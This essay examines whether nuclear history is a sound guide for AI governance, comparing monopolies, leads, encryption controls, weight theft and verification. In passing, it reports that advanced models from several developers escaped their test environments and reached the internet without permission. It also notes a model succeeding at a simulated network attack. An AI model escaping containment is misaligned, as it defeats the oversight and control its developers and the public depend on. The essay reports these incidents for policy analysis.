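Dario Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of the Manhattan Project, to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, when asked how to regulate AI. A 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, which Minval published in Russian, collects these remarks and argues that nuclear history can inspire rules for AI but cannot supply a ready-made model. Other critics reject the comparison outright, though their objections weaken some uses of it more than others.

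### Template, warning or mechanism

People can use a historical case as a *template*, by copying a policy that worked, or as a *warning*, by avoiding one that failed. They can also take a *mechanism* from it, meaning a process of cause and effect, and check whether the same process is at work today. Mirror-imaging, as in Groves's forecasts, is one such mechanism.

A historical case must resemble the new one most closely when it is used as a template for policy, because a policy may have worked for reasons that are absent from the new case. The resemblance can be much looser when the case is used only to suggest a mechanism, since anyone who borrows it still has to check whether it is present in the new case.

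The Foreign Affairs essay mainly objects to using nuclear policy as a template for AI. One of its examples is Belfield's proposal for a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with adequate rules of their own could have powerful chips. The essay argues that much of the nuclear order's success came from things other than the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early bomb programmes under heavy American pressure, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. India, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to build bombs anyway. During the Cuban missile crisis a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo, so the absence of nuclear war is partly due to luck. Copying the treaty for AI would not reproduce the pressure or the luck. This is a good argument against using the treaty as a template, but it has no bearing on why Groves and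 the CIA got their dates wrong.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed how scholars use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to give advice about AI. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, works without recommendations, and works that only want to extend existing agreements to particular uses of AI. That left 43, which she sorted into four problem areas:

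- the early development of transformative technologies and the first attempts to govern them
- international security, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is both a popular model and a much-criticised one
- safety regulation within one country, with lessons from the rules for nuclear power stations

Her central finding is that much of what these works get from the analogy does not depend on a close similarity. They borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, draw lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to get a hearing for ambitious ideas today. Even a difference can be useful, because it can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

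This is convincing for warnings and mechanisms. But Hatz's selection favours the finding, because the 43 do not include critics who dismiss the analogy in a few pages without studying a nuclear case. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of what scholars in general think of it.

### A general-purpose technology

AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* expects artificial general intelligence to follow the path of earlier information technologies and recommends studying how states controlled, or failed to control, those technologies.

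Vermeer compared AI with four technologies whose rules influential people already propose as models for it. The table gives his ratings.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
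| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only nuclear technology has a "yes" in every row. Vermeer thinks its rules would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If AI turned out to pose little risk, he would use the internet as the model, where the American government paid for the early research and then left most decisions to engineers and companies. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the shared norms of genetic engineers and warns against repeating what happened with encryption.

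The history of encryption is the most useful of the other three for judging a lead. Until the 1970s, the American government had the technology almost to itself. Then academics with public research grants invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely. Banks and online shops later depended on it. The National Security Agency tried to stop the grants and failed. The government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted exports, but lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Vermeer judges that the restrictions very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that the people the agency worried about most could still get it. There is also some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors.

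Commercial demand for encryption shortened the government's lead and turned domestic companies against the controls meant to protect it. Nvidia now puts similar pressure on Washington because it wants to sell more chips to China. But unlike encryption, the most capable AI models need a scarce input, chips that few companies can make, so AI falls somewhere between encryption and the bomb.

Commercial use also affects how many rivals there will be. Kennedy's advisers overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons because most countries that could build a bomb decided they did not want one. Few governments will decide they do not want AI. A forecaster who learned from the 1960s to expect restraint would probably be wrong about AI. But mistaking ability for intention, as Kennedy's advisers did, could still mislead someone about whether China is racing to build superintelligence.

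A technology with many uses has many milestones, and the first country to invent something may be slow to use it. *An Imperfect Analogy*, part of a Modern War Institute article on AI and deterrence, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that such technologies take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them first. If hospitals and factories need ten years to make good use of a new model, a six-month lead in building it is worth little. The exception is AI research, where a short lead could be valuable because a developer can immediately put a new model to work on its successor.

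### Companies instead of governments

Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. This is the first difference in Zaidi and Dafoe's own list. Mint rejects the parallel for the same reason and adds that the American government understood exactly what science and technology it was dealing with.

This gives the government of the 1940s too much credit. Groves understood the technology, but the president went almost two years without a formal count of his bombs. Companies also built and ran the large plants under government contract. The real difference is who makes the decisions. Truman could have ordered Groves to explain his forecast, while a president today can pressure an AI developer but cannot give it such an order, as a recent dispute showed. According to Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks, the Defense Department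 labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the courts held that this was unlawful.

Gibbons thinks the comparison helps where it draws attention to the power of individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also treat domestic control as harder and more urgent than international frameworks, and as the task that should come first.

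Private ownership makes the American lead harder for Washington to measure and use, because each company keeps its best models to itself. It also shortens the lead, because AI companies profit from letting as many people as possible use their models, whereas nuclear powers keep tight custody of their weapons. An AI company's customers can include competitors who use its models' outputs to train their own. But selling access also makes part of the lead easier to measure, since anyone can test a product.

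Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was more public and more international than nuclear technology had been. That difference has since narrowed at the frontier, where American developers now withhold their weights and many of their methods. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought AI had lower barriers to entry, while Vermeer considers the threshold extremely high for both technologies. The disagreement is partly about which milestone counts as entry. A small company can build a useful product on an open-weight model, but very few companies can afford to train one of the most capable models.

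AI systems may also fail to do what their owners want. Nuclear safety, according to the Modern War Institute, is ultimately a matter of controlling people. AI safety also involves controlling the system itself, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment without outside help. The atomic monopoly therefore provides no evidence about how long a leader needs to make its technology safe.

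### What a copy of the weights is worth

Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the Foreign Affairs essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, while governments can track and count nuclear materials. Hatz notes that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips much as governments control uranium, concede that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive.

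Suppose an American developer trains a model with an important new ability, and its closest Chinese rival would need seven months to match it, the average lag on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025. After two months, someone steals the weights and gives them to the rival. If the milestone is having a model with this ability, the theft cuts the lead from seven months to two.

The rival takes longer to reach a different milestone, running as many copies of the model at once as the Americans could when they first built it. Suppose the Americans have nine times as much computing power, as Parrack estimates, and both sides use the same share of it to run the model. Two months after the American success, the rival has the weights but can run only about a ninth as many copies. If its stock of chips doubles every year, it reaches the original American number about 38 months after the American success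 (12 × log₂9). If its engineers also halve the chips needed for each copy every year, it gets there in 19 months.

The theft doesn't change these longer leads. Without it, the rival would have had its own model after seven months and would still have been waiting for chips. The calculation makes two doubtful assumptions, that the rival cannot rent chips abroad and that the copies are useful in proportion to their number. But it shows how a theft can end one lead without affecting another.

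The number of copies matters most for large amounts of work, such as automating research or serving a whole economy, and much less when a single success is enough. Kimi K3 completed the British and American testers' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate held and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, and running them does not take a national stock of chips. Real defenders might notice the failures, so the true chance could be lower. But a government that fears cyberattacks cannot rely on a chip shortage to prevent them once others have the weights.

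During its atomic monopoly, the United States similarly had a working bomb before it had enough bombs to fight much of an atomic war. The lessons about uranium apply best to AI used at scale. The history of encryption is a closer comparison for dangerous uses that need few copies.

### A success that leaves no trace

The Modern War Institute article objects that nobody will be able to tell when a rival has built a superintelligence. Even after air filters had picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, some senior officials refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. An AI system releases no such debris, and experts might argue for years about whether it counts as a superintelligence.

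This makes a lead harder to measure. But the filters could not have warned Truman a year before the Soviet test, or counted Soviet bombs after it. Outsiders can test AI models, which gives them steady but partial evidence, and no single event settles whether a rival has caught up. A forecaster who predicts when China will "catch up" can therefore always claim to have been right, unless the forecast names a milestone. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that today's great powers, and their publics, know more about each other than those of the 1940s did.

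Zaidi and Dafoe expected verification to be harder for AI than for nuclear tests and missiles, which other countries can observe without permission. Mauricio Baker, whose study is among Hatz's 43, is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods and institutions early. Baker wants to verify inputs because inspectors can't see the result. Verifying inputs could support an agreement, but an inspector who counted every chip would still not know how capable the best model was.

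### Fear without a Hiroshima

By the time diplomats discussed international control in 1946, the public had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that AI has had no such moment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that advanced models left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed Washington, but according to the essay, they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight because they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those of nuclear war.

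The bombing of Hiroshima helped get radical proposals considered, but it did not produce an agreement, and it gave Stalin a reason to hurry. A comparable AI disaster might persuade governments to accept limits, or it might persuade a follower that it must catch up no matter what. The disaster could therefore shorten a lead as easily as make it safer.

Scientists have also agreed to limit their research without a disaster prompting them. In the 1970s, geneticists worried that bacteria with recombined DNA might spread cancer, and they voluntarily stopped certain experiments. Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere kept to the moratorium. In 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules under which research could resume. Scientists later called for a halt to editing human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the first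 babies with edited genomes.

Vermeer attributes the first success to a small community that shared an understanding of the risks and kept to narrow technical questions. The later debate involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that nobody could settle. The debate over AI is more like the later one. A public call in 2023 for a pause in AI development had no effect, and many of its signatories ignored it.

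### No obvious limit to the advantage

Once a country has a secure second-strike capability, meaning it can strike back after any surprise attack, further nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at that point, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. A country that already has better AI might always gain by improving it further.

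A lead of the same length could matter for much longer if AI has no plateau, meaning no level of capability at which a follower is safe. In that case, the two sides may never reach the mutual vulnerability that made nuclear agreements possible. This is the most serious objection for anyone who hopes that rivalry in AI will lead to treaties, as it did with nuclear weapons.

The strategist Bernard Brodie described the idea behind the plateau in 1946, before a second country had the bomb. He wrote that the chief purpose of the military had been to win wars, and that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". Few strategists would claim to understand AI that well yet. Some uses of AI may also have limits. A piece of software contains only so many flaws, for example, and an attacker gains nothing from a better model once defenders have fixed them all.

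One response is to combine the nuclear case with others. Hatz describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race, in which each side weighs power against the risk of catastrophe, with a patent race, in which the first to succeed gains a special advantage. In the model, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. Spending on safety can also increase the risk, because a developer with better safeguards may deploy a less mature system sooner. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they give a reason to check whether a developer uses its safety research to be more careful or to move faster.

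### A sample of one

The atomic monopoly happened once, and a single large shock could have changed how it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise against treating its outcome as the main evidence. They recommend studying the many moments during the episode when people received information, formed beliefs and decided what to do.

The history of nuclear weapons offers a fair amount of evidence about forecasting. The German bomb, the bomber and missile gaps and the Chinese test all show what officials did with thin information about a rival, and their errors went in both directions. These cases are not fully independent, since they all concern the American government and some involve the same people, but they are better evidence than a single case. Only the United States has ever held a nuclear monopoly, so there is just one case of how a country uses one. The history therefore supports claims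 about how officials misjudge rivals better than claims about what a leader will do with its lead.

The sample of AI leads is already larger than the sample of nuclear leads, because Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months comes from repeated comparisons of Chinese and American models. These comparisons cover only released models and ordinary progress, so they could mislead if AI systems began to do most of the research. Until then, anyone who forecasts the lead on a named benchmark can check the forecast within about a year, whereas Groves and his critics waited four years for one result to check theirs against.
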